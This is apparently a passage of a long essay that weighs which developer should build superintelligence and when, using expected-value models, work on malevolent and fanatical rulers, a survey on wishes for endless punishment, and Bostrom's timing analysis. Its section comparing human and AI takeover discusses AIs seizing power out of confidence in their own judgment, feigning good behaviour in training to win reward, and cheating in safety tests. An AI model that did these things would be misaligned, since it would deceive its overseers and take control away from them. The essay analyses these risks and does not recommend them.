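On the total view, even 6% of the universe could be worth a lot. Suppose a selfish ruler gives away 6% of its resources and is as mistaken about what is good as the decent developer in the earlier table, so only 1% of the gift goes to the best use. The best use then gets 0.06% of all resources, compared with 1% under the decent developer. On a linear view, the decent developer's outcome is about 17 times better. On the bounded view from the same table, the selfish ruler's outcome scores 0.45 and the decent developer's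 scores almost 1.

These figures hold only if whatever the ruler keeps for itself is harmless. A ruler doesn't have to be sadistic to be dangerous, because indifference can also do terrible harm. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, and according to Forethought it now kills over 70 billion land animals a year, although hardly anyone involved wants the animals to suffer. If miserable digital workers built the ruler's shrines, their suffering could outweigh the good done by everything it gave to charity.

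### Futures worse than extinction

If a malicious developer gets what it wants, the future may contain more suffering than happiness, in which case *v* is negative on the total view. The developer's success could be worse than both nobody building superintelligence and its own AI killing everyone.

In the earlier example with invented numbers, *u* is 0, *L* is 0.5 and the value of shared power, *s*, is 0.4. If the malicious developer's rule would have a *v* of −1, the average value of an aligned future, *w*, is −0.3. The expected value of this developer finishing first is −0.03 if *a* is 0.1 and −0.27 if *a* is 0.9, so anything that helps the developer control its AI makes the expected outcome worse.

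This is awkward for anyone who publishes alignment research, because malicious developers can read it too. Suppose a new technique would raise *a* by the same amount for the malicious developer and for a better one with a *w* of 0.45. Publishing it would do more good than harm only if the malicious developer had less than a 60% chance of finishing first. If *v* for the malicious developer were −9, that limit would fall to about 9%.

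People who think suffering matters more than happiness have even more reason to worry. On a moderate suffering-focused view, one unit of suffering might count as much as 100 units of happiness. As with threats, a ruler who used 2% of its resources to torment its enemies could then make the future worse than extinction, even if everyone else flourished.

On views like this, a small chance of malice can outweigh everything else. Suppose the winner is 99% likely to be a kind developer who makes the whole universe happy, except for one part in a million where people suffer by accident. There is a 1% chance that the winner is malicious and devotes a tenth of the universe to cruelty. Malice then causes about 1,000 times as much expected suffering as accidents do. If suffering counts 1,000 times as much as happiness, the 1% chance of a malicious winner cancels out the 99% chance of a kind one.

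On the most extreme view, negative utilitarianism, only suffering counts. No future can be better than an empty one, so a scale that puts the best future at 1 and extinction at 0 makes no sense. A ruler who covered the galaxies with lifeless monuments would be better than a kind one whose vast civilisation still contained a little misery. Most people will find this very hard to accept. But someone could give suffering far less weight than this and still think that keeping malicious people away from superintelligence matters more than choosing among the other developers.

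### Malevolent leaders

The chance of a malicious winner depends partly on what kind of people reach power. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) focuses on four personality traits that tend to occur together, which psychologists call the Dark Tetrad. Machiavellian people manipulate others for their own ends. Narcissists have an inflated sense of their importance and crave admiration. Psychopaths are callous and feel little guilt, and sadists enjoy hurting people. Everybody has these traits to some degree, but Althaus and Baumann are worried about the few people who have at least some of them to an extreme degree.

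They argue that Hitler, Stalin and Mao were malevolent. Hitler had the men who plotted to kill him in 1944 hanged with piano wire and, according to his minister Albert Speer, loved watching the film of their deaths. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims. Malevolent people may be more common among political, military and business leaders than in the general population, because narcissists and Machiavellians are often obsessed with power and may be good at getting it.

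The historical evidence is weaker than these examples suggest. Historians may look harder for cruelty in leaders who caused disasters and overlook it in leaders who did good. Political instability or extremist ideas might also explain the atrocities better than anyone's personality. Althaus and Baumann accept both points, but note that some people who rose to power in autocracies, such as Mikhail Gorbachev and Lee Kuan Yew, enacted relatively beneficial policies. Absolute rulers would probably not differ so much if personality made no difference.

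Althaus and Baumann warn that a malevolent dictator with superintelligence could rule forever and cause astronomical suffering. They also expect malevolent people to take more risks and ignore more warnings when developing AI, so a malicious developer may have a lower *a*. If *w* is −0.3, that recklessness would reduce the expected harm, but the malicious developer winning would still be a disaster if a better one could have won instead.

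Outsiders may find it hard to tell which developers are malevolent. Psychologists mostly use interviews and questionnaires to test for malevolence, and a clever person can lie in both. Doctors and courts rarely see malevolent people who control their impulses, so the ones experts have studied are probably not the most dangerous. Many dictators convinced people they were selfless visionaries. A founder's charm and stated concern for humanity are therefore poor evidence of good intentions.

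Still, a sadist might not want to hurt very many people. If cruelty is like other selfish pleasures, a few thousand victims may be enough, and the rest of the universe could be fine. One LessWrong commenter made a similar guess about dictators in general, arguing that power-hungry people rarely care what happens in galaxies they will never see. Another commenter thought this was obviously wrong, because people have strong and often ugly opinions about how everyone should live. Even a purely selfish ruler might seize distant matter as a store of energy and leave no room there for anyone else.

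### Fanatics

Althaus thinks fanatics may be more worrying than sadists. A sadist enjoys making people suffer but may tire of it. A fanatic may believe that it is morally good for wrongdoers to suffer and that most people are wrongdoers, which would be a reason to punish all of them.

Althaus and several colleagues develop this argument in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*. They define fanatics as people who are absolutely certain of their beliefs, divide the world into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and will use any means to win. Martin Luther King had radical convictions but was not a fanatic in this sense, because he listened to evidence, built coalitions and rejected violence. By their count, fanaticism was a major cause of eight of the ten worst intentional mass killings since 1800, including the Holocaust and the Taiping Rebellion. The exceptions are the First World War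 and King Leopold's rule in the Congo, where the main motive was greed.

Althaus argues that counting only intentional killings does not make this result circular, because not everyone who kills deliberately has murderous beliefs. Some kill for money or strategic advantage, as Leopold's men did. He leaves out famine and disease because a superintelligence could presumably end both, and what happens afterwards will depend mainly on what powerful people want.

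He makes a similar point about wild animals. Someone who loves wilderness doesn't value the pain of the animals in it, and might accept a technology that removed the pain or agree to a trade. Someone who thinks suffering is deserved would refuse. This is a good reason to expect intended suffering to last longer, but not to ignore suffering that is only a side effect. Factory farming has grown as people have become richer, even though they could easily afford to treat the animals better.

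A developer doesn't have to come from a fanatical state to do great harm. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a commenter pointed to the killing of between 500,000 and a million people in Indonesia in 1965–66, which the United States encouraged and aided by supplying intelligence. Althaus agreed that this was among the worst atrocities of the century and blamed it on fanatical anti-communism. He argued that democracies commit such crimes by evading their own safeguards, and that a free press, courts and elections help them correct themselves. If he is right, the safety of a democratic developer depends on those institutions surviving its victory, and with lasting control it could abolish them.

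Fanatics could also do enormous harm without ruling everyone. Althaus and colleagues think fanatics might hold part of the universe permanently, because defence may be easier than attack and AI surveillance could suppress any revolt. Even 1% of the reachable universe is about 200 million galaxies. If fanatics devoted that 1% to punishment, and suffering counted 100 times as much as happiness, a shared future otherwise worth 0.4 would be worth about −0.6. A low *L* is therefore less reassuring when the developer is a fanatic.

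Superintelligent advice might not change a fanatic's mind either. Yudkowsky's imaginary terrorists were humble enough to let their AI correct them, partly because only careful thinkers could have built it. Althaus and colleagues object that real terrorists could steal a working system and remain as dogmatic as before. They imagine a religious dictator who gets a superintelligence in 2040, after a lifetime of torturing and executing people. To tell him the truth, the AI would have to convince him that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities. He might much prefer an AI that made the world match his beliefs. If he wishes he were a better person, he may mean more devout and unyielding. The researchers suggest that some fanatics could be persuaded to reflect by telling them that if they are right, learning more can only vindicate them.

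### A survey on endless punishment

Althaus and colleagues surveyed 3,082 adults in the United States, Britain, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia to find out how common such wishes are. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how much they agreed that if hell didn't exist, "we should create it" to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever. Two similar statements were that the world should have a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever, and that the participant would create such a system if they could. Participants also answered separate questions about how long the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and what proportion of humanity deserves it forever.

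People often contradict themselves on questions like these, so the researchers counted only participants who agreed with a statement, chose "forever" as the length of the punishment, and said that at least 1% of humanity (about 80 million people) deserves it. For the statement about hell, 11–14% of participants in the United States, Britain and Pakistan met all three conditions, compared with 19–25% in China, Turkey and Saudi Arabia. Figures for the other statements were somewhat lower. Althaus has summarised the results as about 16–19% of Chinese respondents and 10–14% of Americans.

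All these figures come from the 1,084 people who remained after the researchers removed careless or dishonest answers. They excluded anyone who failed an attention check, admitted to answering dishonestly or gave an impossible age. They also excluded anyone whose answers for the share of humanity that deserved an extremely happy life and the share that deserved endless pain added up to more than 110%.

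Some readers doubted this was enough. In one table, a quarter of Chinese respondents seemed to think that at least 58% of humanity deserved unbearable pain forever, and one reader suspected that many had answered at random. Althaus replied that the table included almost everyone who took part, whatever the quality of their answers. After filtering, a quarter of Chinese respondents still put the share at 10% or more. The reader thought that if so many Chinese participants had been careless, more careless ones had probably passed the filter in China than in Britain or America.

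Random answers can't explain the whole result. Someone choosing at random would agree with the statement about hell three times in seven and pick "forever" as the length of punishment one time in 11, so they would meet all the conditions only about 4% of the time. Someone who moved every slider to the maximum would fail the check on totals. When the researchers applied even stricter rules, which left 748 people, they got similar though slightly less punitive results.

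The data from some countries are still poor. Only 13% of the Pakistani participants passed the checks. Among those who did, 51% agreed that people should create hell, but only about 11% met all three conditions. Online samples may also differ from the public. In one American sample, 39% were atheists or agnostics, compared with about 14% in another. Someone hurrying through a paid survey may also take the question about hell to mean "are evil people bad?" The comparison between countries is therefore less reliable than the finding that such wishes are not extremely rare.

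Wanting to create hell correlated at only 0.25 with sadism, and at 0.26 to 0.37 with several measures of fanaticism. A test for sadism would therefore miss many of the people who say they want endless punishment. Hardly any of them would personally torture someone, but Althaus and colleagues point out that a ruler with a powerful enough AI might only have to state a wish, which is as easy as answering a survey. The results are also a problem for anyone who wants an AI to act on the wishes of all humanity, unless reflection would change many of those wishes.

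### Human takeover and AI takeover

If some human rulers would be worse than extinction, losing control to an AI might be better than being ruled by them. Davidson considers this in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), which he calls a rough research note. He first argues that AIs would probably live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would. Evolution favoured selfishness whenever our ancestors could get away with it, and people still often benefit from behaving badly. Developers try to reward AIs only for good behaviour, and can watch them far more closely than a society can watch its members.

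But the humans and AIs that would seize power aren't random samples, so we should compare those humans with those AIs, and this could reverse the result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that we score values by how good they are, and that human scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. AI scores average 1, but have a standard deviation of 3 because nobody knows what future AIs will want. If only those who score below −1 seize power, the average human who does so scores about −1.5 and the average AI about −2.8. The AIs that seize power are then worse than the humans who do, even though AIs are better on average.

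Davidson thinks this picture is too simple, because seizing power depends less on having bad goals than on being unwilling to respect laws and other people's control. A well-meaning AI might take over because it was sure it could do more good that way. Suppose the AIs that take over are the quarter least willing to accept control, and this willingness correlates at only 0.3 with good values. Their average score is then about −0.1. Among humans the correlation may be much higher, since callous people are often power-hungry too. If it is 0.8, and the 16% least willing to accept control take over, their average score is about −1.2.

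He also argues that AIs are less likely than humans to be sadistic or vengeful. An AI with strange goals might waste the universe, but it would have no particular reason to torture anyone. An AI able to take over would also be clever enough to avoid some disastrous mistakes, such as mishandling other groups' threats, though a human who followed AI advice could avoid them too. On the other hand, he notes that people are often cruel for practical reasons, and a ruler with absolute power would have fewer of those. He leans towards thinking that AI takeover would be less bad than human takeover.

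Davidson's own main doubt arises because developers may increasingly train AIs on automated tasks that reward success instead of kindness. Such an AI might come to care about finishing quickly, using resources efficiently and writing tidy code, and a universe run for those purposes could contain little of value. He still expects the AI to pick up some concern for people from the rest of its training.

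Several LessWrong commenters thought that he was right if alignment is easy and wrong if it is hard. An AI clever enough to take over would behave well during training whatever its goals, because good behaviour earns rewards. Its kindness would therefore not be evidence of what it wanted. Others pointed out that AIs often learn the wrong lesson from their rewards, as when a system meant to identify tumours learned to identify rulers instead. In the tests described earlier, every model that Britain's AI Security Institute examined tried to cheat at least sometimes, which is another reason not to rely too heavily on how pleasant AIs seem in conversation.

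A commenter also objected that AIs are much more likely than humans to cause extinction, since almost no humans want it. A critic answered that no human has ever had enough power to make everyone else unnecessary. Hitler needed followers, but with obedient machines he might have killed over 95% of humanity. The commenter replied that some survivors would still be far better than none, because they might one day build something better. They would be much less likely to do so if the ruler had lasting control.

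Even if Davidson is right, people may still have good reason to try to align AI. He compares an AI takeover with rule by a human who seized power, and many aligned futures would contain no such ruler. If a fifth of aligned futures end in a human takeover worth 0.05 and the rest are worth 0.4, the average is 0.33, which is much better than an AI takeover worth 0.1. More human takeovers would lower that average, and one commenter concluded that companies should guard their models more carefully against theft. Anyone able and willing to steal a superintelligence would probably be a much worse ruler than the average person.

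## The better developer against the earlier or later date

In the four cases from the beginning, either a well-intentioned or a malicious developer finishes first, in 2030 or in 2035, and the loser never catches up. Suppose for now that the winner gets exactly what it wants. On the total view, the best case is that the well-intentioned developer wins in 2030, because people start to flourish five years sooner. The second best is that it wins in 2035. If the malicious developer would fill the future with more suffering than happiness, its victory in 2035 comes third and its victory in 2030 comes last, because the later date delays the misery by five years.

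An earlier date is therefore better only if the result is good. And no delay makes the malicious developer's success preferable to the other's. If the well-intentioned developer took a thousand years, humanity might well die out first, and the expected value of waiting would fall towards zero. But the malicious developer's future is below zero. (A merely selfish developer is different. Its future might be worth something, and then a long enough wait for a better one would be a mistake.)

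The order within each pair can reverse if the date affects whether the AI obeys. In the earlier examples with invented numbers, the average value of an aligned future was 0.45 for a well-intentioned developer and −0.3 for a malicious one, and an AI takeover was worth 0. Suppose *a*, the chance that the AI is aligned to its developer, is 0.3 in 2030, and five more years of research might raise it to 0.5 for everyone.

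| Case | Expected value if *a* stays at 0.3 | Expected value if *a* rises to 0.5 by 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Well-intentioned, 2030 | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| Well-intentioned, 2035 | very slightly less than 0.135 | 0.225 |
| Malicious, 2035 | very slightly better than −0.09 | −0.15 |
| Malicious, 2030 | −0.09 | −0.09 |

If research makes AI easier to control, it is better for the well-intentioned developer to take its time and for the malicious one to rush and lose control of its AI. In both columns, though, either well-intentioned case is better than either malicious one.

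### What a year of delay costs

Five years of delay can look like an enormous loss. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many lives humanity loses by not yet having settled the Virgo Supercluster, the group of roughly 10¹³ stars that includes our own galaxy and its neighbors. With technologies that engineers have already sketched, each star could power about 10⁴² computations a second, and simulating a human brain takes perhaps 10¹⁷. The supercluster could therefore support 10³⁸ simulated people at a time. If each lives for a century, every year of delay loses about 10³⁶ lives. If only biological people count, and 10 billion could live around each star, a year of delay still loses about 10²¹ lives. That is over 10 trillion every second, more than a thousand times the number of people now alive.

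Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian should put reducing existential risk ahead of speeding up technology, because galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay people could realistically cause would last years or decades. He calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

If the galaxies stay usable for a billion years, losing 1% of the chance to settle them is about as bad as losing 1% of that time, or 10 million years. By the same reasoning, a five-year delay is as bad as an extra risk of one in 200 million. Someone with the total view should therefore prefer superintelligence in 2035 to superintelligence in 2030 if the wait makes a good future even slightly more likely. Replacing a developer who would become a permanent tyrant with a decent one also counts as reducing existential risk.

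He argued that the conclusion doesn't require utilitarianism. It holds for people who care about friendship, beauty or noble character, as long as they don't value each person less because many others exist, and don't discount the future. He thought some discounting would be harmless. But discounting at a constant rate would ruin the argument. At 1% a year, each year of delay reduces the value of the whole future by about 1%, so reducing the risk by one percentage point would justify only about a year's delay.

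The argument also depends on later centuries being much safer than this one, as the Effective Altruism Forum post *Summary: High Risk, Low Reward* explains. If every century had a 10% chance of ending humanity, we could expect to last only about 950 more years, and reducing the risk by one percentage point would be worth about nine and a half years of delay instead of 10 million. According to the post, reducing risk could still be overwhelmingly valuable if the world improved quickly and people eliminated most later risks. An aligned superintelligence is one of the more plausible ways for that to happen, so this is a better objection to Bostrom's figure than to waiting for a good developer.

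### How long to wait for a better developer

Nobody could safely wait 10 million years, because something else would probably destroy humanity first. How long is it worth waiting, then?

Suppose a mediocre developer could finish now, with an expected value of *E*₁, and a better one could finish later, with an expected value of *E*₂. Both values are positive, and *R* is the ratio *E*₂/*E*₁. During the wait there is a yearly risk *h* of losing everything, for example in a nuclear war. The chance of getting through *t* years is e^(−*ht*), so it is better to wait as long as

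*E*₂ × e^(−*ht*) > *E*₁.

Dividing both sides by *E*₁ and taking logarithms shows that the wait is worthwhile up to

*t* = ln(*R*) / *h*.

The same formula roughly works for those who care only about people now alive. The main danger to people now alive is ordinary death. Someone who can expect to live another 40 years has about a 2.5% chance of dying each year.

| How many times better the later developer is (*R*) | *h* = 0.2% | *h* = 1% | People alive now, 2.5% |
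|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 48 years | 10 years | 4 years |
| 2 | 347 years | 69 years | 28 years |
| 10 | 1,151 years | 230 years | 92 years |
| 100 | 2,303 years | 461 years | 184 years |

A yearly risk of 0.2% adds up to about 18% over a century, and 1% a year adds up to about 63%. Even at the higher rate, a developer who would finish in 2035 needs to be only about 5% better than one who would finish in 2030. For people alive now, the later developer needs to be about 13% better.

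The last column ignores the years people live while they wait. Counting those years makes little difference when superintelligence would extend life enormously. For example, if one developer has a 50% chance of giving everyone 1,400 more years now, and another is certain to do so later, counting them raises the longest worthwhile wait only from 28 years to 29.

How long one should wait for a better developer can depend heavily on one's theory of value. In the earlier example of three developers, the exact developer put everything to the best use and the decent one only 1%. Suppose both are sure to control their AIs and keep their lead, and the yearly risk from waiting is 0.2%. On the linear view, the exact developer is 100 times as good, and one should wait up to 2,303 years for it. On the bounded view, it is only 0.005% better, and one should wait up to about nine days.

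The formula doesn't apply if the developer who could finish now is malicious and *E*₁ is negative. Any wait is then better, even one that ends in extinction.

### How long to wait for safety

Sometimes the choice is between an earlier and a later launch by the same developer. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) cites a simple model of this choice that Binder published in 2021. In this model, waiting exposes humanity to "state" risk, which builds up for as long as the world stays vulnerable. Launching a superintelligence brings a one-off "transition" risk that the AI is misaligned.

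If *a*(*t*) is the chance that an AI launched at time *t* is aligned, and *h* is the yearly risk from everything else, the overall chance of success is *a*(*t*) × e^(−*ht*). Waiting improves this chance as long as *a*'s proportional growth rate is higher than *h*, so the best time to launch is when the two are equal. For example, if another year of research would raise *a* from 0.5 to 0.51, a 2% improvement, the year is worth waiting for if *h* is below 2%.

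If research reduces the chance of misalignment at a steady rate *r*, the best time to launch is when that chance has fallen to *h*/(*h* + *r*). If *r* is 10% a year and *h* is 0.2%, one should wait until the risk is about 2%, which takes 32 years from a starting risk of 50%. If *h* is 1%, one should launch after 17 years, at a risk of 9%. For someone who counts only their own chance of living to see the launch, and whose risk of dying is 2.5% a year, the figures are nine years and 20%. People who agree about all the facts can therefore disagree by decades about the right date.

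In this model, the best date doesn't depend on how good the developer is, provided that its success would be good and an AI takeover would be worth 0. Doubling the value of the future the developer would create doubles both the gain from waiting for more safety and the loss if a war breaks out first.

The answer depends heavily on *h*, and people disagree about its value. *Differential technological development* used a survey from a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk to estimate whether faster AI progress would make extinction more or less likely. On a simple reading of the survey, faster progress could easily reduce the total risk, because an advanced AI could help with the other dangers. *How do AI timelines affect existential risk* gives the general rule that delay tends to reduce the total risk if AI is dangerous compared with everything else, and to raise it otherwise. A 2008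 survey is weak evidence about the dangers of AI today, but the rule is sensible. If *a* is low enough, almost any plausible estimate of the other risks favours waiting, as long as waiting makes AI safer.

### What is best for people alive now

Bostrom's 2026 paper is about people who already exist. He objects to comparing superintelligence to Russian roulette, because a person who declines to play is safe. He compares humanity instead to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a dangerous operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die fairly soon unless medicine improves dramatically. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies, and Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

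He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. The average person alive today can expect to live for another 40 years or so. With an aligned superintelligence, Bostrom assumes that everyone would have the health of a 20-year-old in a rich country for as long as they lived. People that age have about a 0.07% chance of dying each year, which if it never rose would give a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it increases life expectancy when

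(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%.

More generally, let *m*₀ and *m*₁ be the yearly chances of death before and after a successful launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ the quality of life before and after. Launching then increases expected life-years, adjusted for quality, if

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀).

If life after the launch were twice as good as now, the highest worthwhile risk would be 98.6%. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, without improving life's quality, the highest worthwhile risk would be 33%.

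Bostrom assumes that life would be worth living either way, and he leaves aside who builds the AI. But the inequality shows how little a developer's faults might matter if we count only years of life. Suppose a harsh ruler would make life only a tenth as good as it is now but let people live for 1,400 years. Launching would still be worthwhile at any risk below 71%. Most people would probably refuse this even if it were safe, which is a reason to doubt that the value of a life is just its length multiplied by its quality. If the ruler would make life worse than death, launching would not be worthwhile at any risk.

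Of course, people could also launch superintelligence later, when it is safer. If the starting risk is *p* and research reduces it at rate *r*, the delay that gives people alive now the most expected years of life is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln(*p* × (*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)),

or zero if this is negative. The table shows some of Bostrom's results. One of his figures, 14.3 years for a starting risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year, seems to be a mistake. A commenter recalculated it as 31.4 years, which is what the formula gives.

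| Yearly reduction in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | no delay | no delay | no delay | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | no delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

Long delays are best only when the starting risk is high and safety research is fairly slow. If the research is very fast, AI soon becomes safe enough without a long delay, and if it is extremely slow, people die during the wait while safety hardly improves.

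Discounting the future usually favours a longer delay, because the centuries of extra life count for less while the danger of dying soon still counts almost in full. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the highest risk worth accepting to develop superintelligence now rather than never drops from 97% to about 44%. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, the best delay rises from zero to 29 years. But discounting favours a shorter delay if life after superintelligence would be much better than life now, since an impatient person wants the better life sooner.

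People may also value a tenth extra century less than the first. Few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once. When Bostrom allows for this, using typical estimates from health economics, the best delays become somewhat longer. If life after superintelligence is twice as good, the discount rate is 3%, and the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay rises from 6.7 years to 8.4, and the risk at launch is still about 21%.

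Giving extra weight to the worst off makes the best date earlier. Old and sick people can't wait long for a safer AI, and those with miserable lives have less to lose. Bostrom thinks the lower life expectancy in poor countries also favours an earlier date, and that their younger populations only partly offset this.

Someone could object that 70 years is enough for anyone, and that the young deserve priority because they haven't had theirs yet. That view would favour a longer delay. Bostrom suspects that extra years seem worthless in old age mostly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study that asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of a year of life they would trade for excellent health. Over two in three would part with no more than a month.

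### When to pause

Safety research will probably progress faster at some times than at others. Before a superintelligence exists, researchers have to guess what it will be like. Once developers have built one but not yet released it widely, they can test it and use it to help with the research. Bostrom thinks they might make very rapid progress for a few months and then slow down as they run out of easy problems.

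In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the system is ready now. The risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% for the next year, 5% for the five years after that, and 2% from then on. The best pause is 1.3 years if the starting risk is 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it is 80% or more. Progress slows at exactly those two points, so the results mostly reflect where he chose to put the boundaries between stages.

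A year's pause may add much more safety at the end of development than at the beginning. Bostrom summarises his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some of his scenarios, the best choice is to build the system sooner than planned, to leave more time for testing. This advice is risky for a developer that might not stop to test, and it assumes that developers can safely study a system powerful enough to be worth studying.

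Better medicine would make waiting less harmful. Bostrom thinks that if doctors were about to reduce the effects of ageing by 90%, a 50-year delay might harm people alive now no more than a ten-year delay would otherwise. But if weaker AIs made new plagues and wars more likely, it would be better to launch superintelligence sooner.

### Objections to counting only people alive now

Bostrom leaves the impersonal analysis, which would count possible future generations, for later work, and he warned in a preface to the LessWrong version that he might never do it. It would probably follow his 2003 paper, where he argued that if speed and safety conflict, someone with the total view should always choose safety, while someone who cares only about existing people has to weigh the risk of extinction against the risk of dying of old age first. The two papers therefore contradict each other much less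 than they seem to.

In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objected that even people who exist now want things besides years of healthy life, such as for their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom agreed, but said that concern for one's children favours a later date while concern for one's parents favours an earlier one. He also said he was treating the person-affecting view as one part of a more plausible view, like one party in a "moral parliament", rather than defending it as correct.

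Another commenter thought the person-affecting view was too implausible to be worth exploring. If earlier generations had followed it, they would have risked everything for tiny chances of immortality, and we might not be here. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on people who might exist in the distant future, so ordinary politics is closer to the person-affecting view than to the total view. The commenter answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. That seems right, and even a little concern for future people matters a great deal.

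A third commenter showed this by changing the model so that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay rises from 8 months to 11 years. The longer delay lowers life expectancy from 1,120 years to 1,008 and the risk at launch from about 19% to about 6%. If people would give up half of their life expectancy, the delay is at least 28 years in every case Bostrom considered.

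The same commenter noticed that the simplest model treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as a plan to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years each. The plan is obviously monstrous, yet the gamble is even worse on the total view, because survivors of the plan could have descendants. Bostrom replied that the model shows only the conditions under which life expectancy increases, and that calling the 97% risk acceptable would be highly misleading. He added that killing people by lottery may be wrong in ways that allowing technology to advance is not, even if the two have the same expected results.

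The model also leaves out fates worse than death, which is a serious omission for anyone choosing between developers. One commenter argued that powerful people might align AI to themselves and keep everyone else in servitude forever. Suppose a launch has a 50% chance of success, and success gives people 1,400 years of life, for an expected benefit of 700 years. If a tenth of the successes put a tyrant in power who made those years as bad as ordinary life is good, the expected benefit would fall to 560. If the tyrant made life ten times as bad as that, it would fall to −70.

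The mathematician Olle Häggström is angrier. In *Full speed ahead!*, he doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for the prospect of living to 1,000. He fears that politicians and AI companies will use Bostrom's paper as an excuse to hurry, and that Bostrom can then say he was only working out what one view implies. Kulveit made a similar complaint, and Bostrom accepted that people might well quote the paper this way. But Bostrom writes in the paper that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and people who care mostly about their own families have good reason to want the calculation.

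### How the date changes the developer

In practice, the date and the developer aren't separate choices, because delay can change who wins. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* considers a scenario in which AI fully automates AI research only by the end of 2045. It predicts that the United States and China will by then be about equally likely to be in the lead. For a scenario with an earlier date, but still after 2027, it predicts that governments and companies will have had time to get used to AI, and that the world will also be dealing with other effects of AI, possibly including more propaganda and a higher risk of biological attacks.

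Anyone who waits for a better developer therefore has to consider who else might finish in the meantime. Waiting does little harm if the mediocre developer finishes first anyway, but it can do much more if a reckless one does. Suppose that each year there is a 10% chance that a reckless company launches an AI that kills everyone, on top of a 1% risk from everything else. The longest worthwhile wait for a developer twice as good then falls from 69 years to about six.

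A pause can also favour worse developers. Bostrom warns that it could drive research underground, or towards less scrupulous companies and less cooperative countries. If governments exempted national security, the work might move to the military, with less public oversight and perhaps less competent safety research.

He is more sympathetic to a pause in which the leading developer uses up some of its own lead to make its AI safer. Such a pause needs no new regulator, and it ends by itself when a rival catches up. But the leading developers are only a few months apart, so the pause would have to be short.

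A pause of a few months might still be valuable. At the rate of progress Bostrom assumes for the first stage of testing, 3.6 months would reduce a 50% risk to about 35%. For a developer whose aligned future would be worth 0.45, this would raise the expected value of its finishing first from 0.225 to 0.29. If the rival who might overtake it during the pause is the worse and more careless developer from the earlier example, with an expected value of 0.075, the pause is worthwhile when the chance of being overtaken is below 31%. If the rival is malicious, with an expected value of −0.09, the limit is about 18%.

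A careful developer in a close race may therefore be right to take risks that it would never take if it had no competitors. An agreement between rivals could reduce this pressure. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were about equally advanced, both sides could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors to check that their biggest AI centres were idle.

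## Consent, fair shares and loyalty

Suppose a company is certain to keep control of its superintelligence and would use it to create a future worth 0.9, in which almost everyone flourishes for billions of years. On the total view, there is little to complain about. But people might still object that the company would share the benefits unfairly, that nobody gave it the right to decide, or that it comes from the wrong country.

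### Fair shares

On the total view, who gets the benefits doesn't matter. Suppose one developer would give each of ten people a welfare of 10, and another would give one person 91 and the other nine 1 each. Both totals are 100, so the developers tie. They also tie on a person-affecting view that adds up the effects on people now alive.

Egalitarians, who think inequality is bad in itself, prefer the first developer. So do prioritarians, who think a benefit matters more the worse off the person who gets it. If a prioritarian adds up the square roots of people's welfare, for example, the equal future scores 31.6 and the unequal one 18.5. The unequal future would score higher only if its best-off member had a welfare of at least 512, which would make its total welfare more than five times as large.

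Neither theory necessarily protects people alive today. If everyone who will ever live counts equally, the 10³² people who could live around other stars outnumber today's 8 billion by more than 10²² to one. A prioritarian might then let everyone alive today stay poor if this did slightly more for their worst-off descendants. To avoid this conclusion, one needs a reason to give living people a special claim.

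In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) ask how the arrival of superintelligence should change the weight that people with many different views already give to things like equality and consent. They don't defend a particular theory of justice. One of their examples is a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. If superintelligence might kill everyone, she bears part of the risk, so fairness requires that she get a share of the benefits if it goes well.

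If a person can expect to live another 70 years, a 10% risk of extinction reduces her life expectancy by seven years. Nobody can compensate her if she dies, so success would have to give her almost eight extra years to make up for the risk, since 90% of 77.8 is 70. But a developer that gave her eight years and kept the galaxies for itself would only have made up for the risk, and few people would call that a fair share.

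Even a very small share could be worth a lot. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if the world economy grew 50 to 75 times larger, 5% of it could pay everyone $40,000 a year. They conclude that in a world this rich, whether the powerful are generous at all matters more than how generous they are on average. They call this minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the symbol mathematicians use for a tiny quantity.

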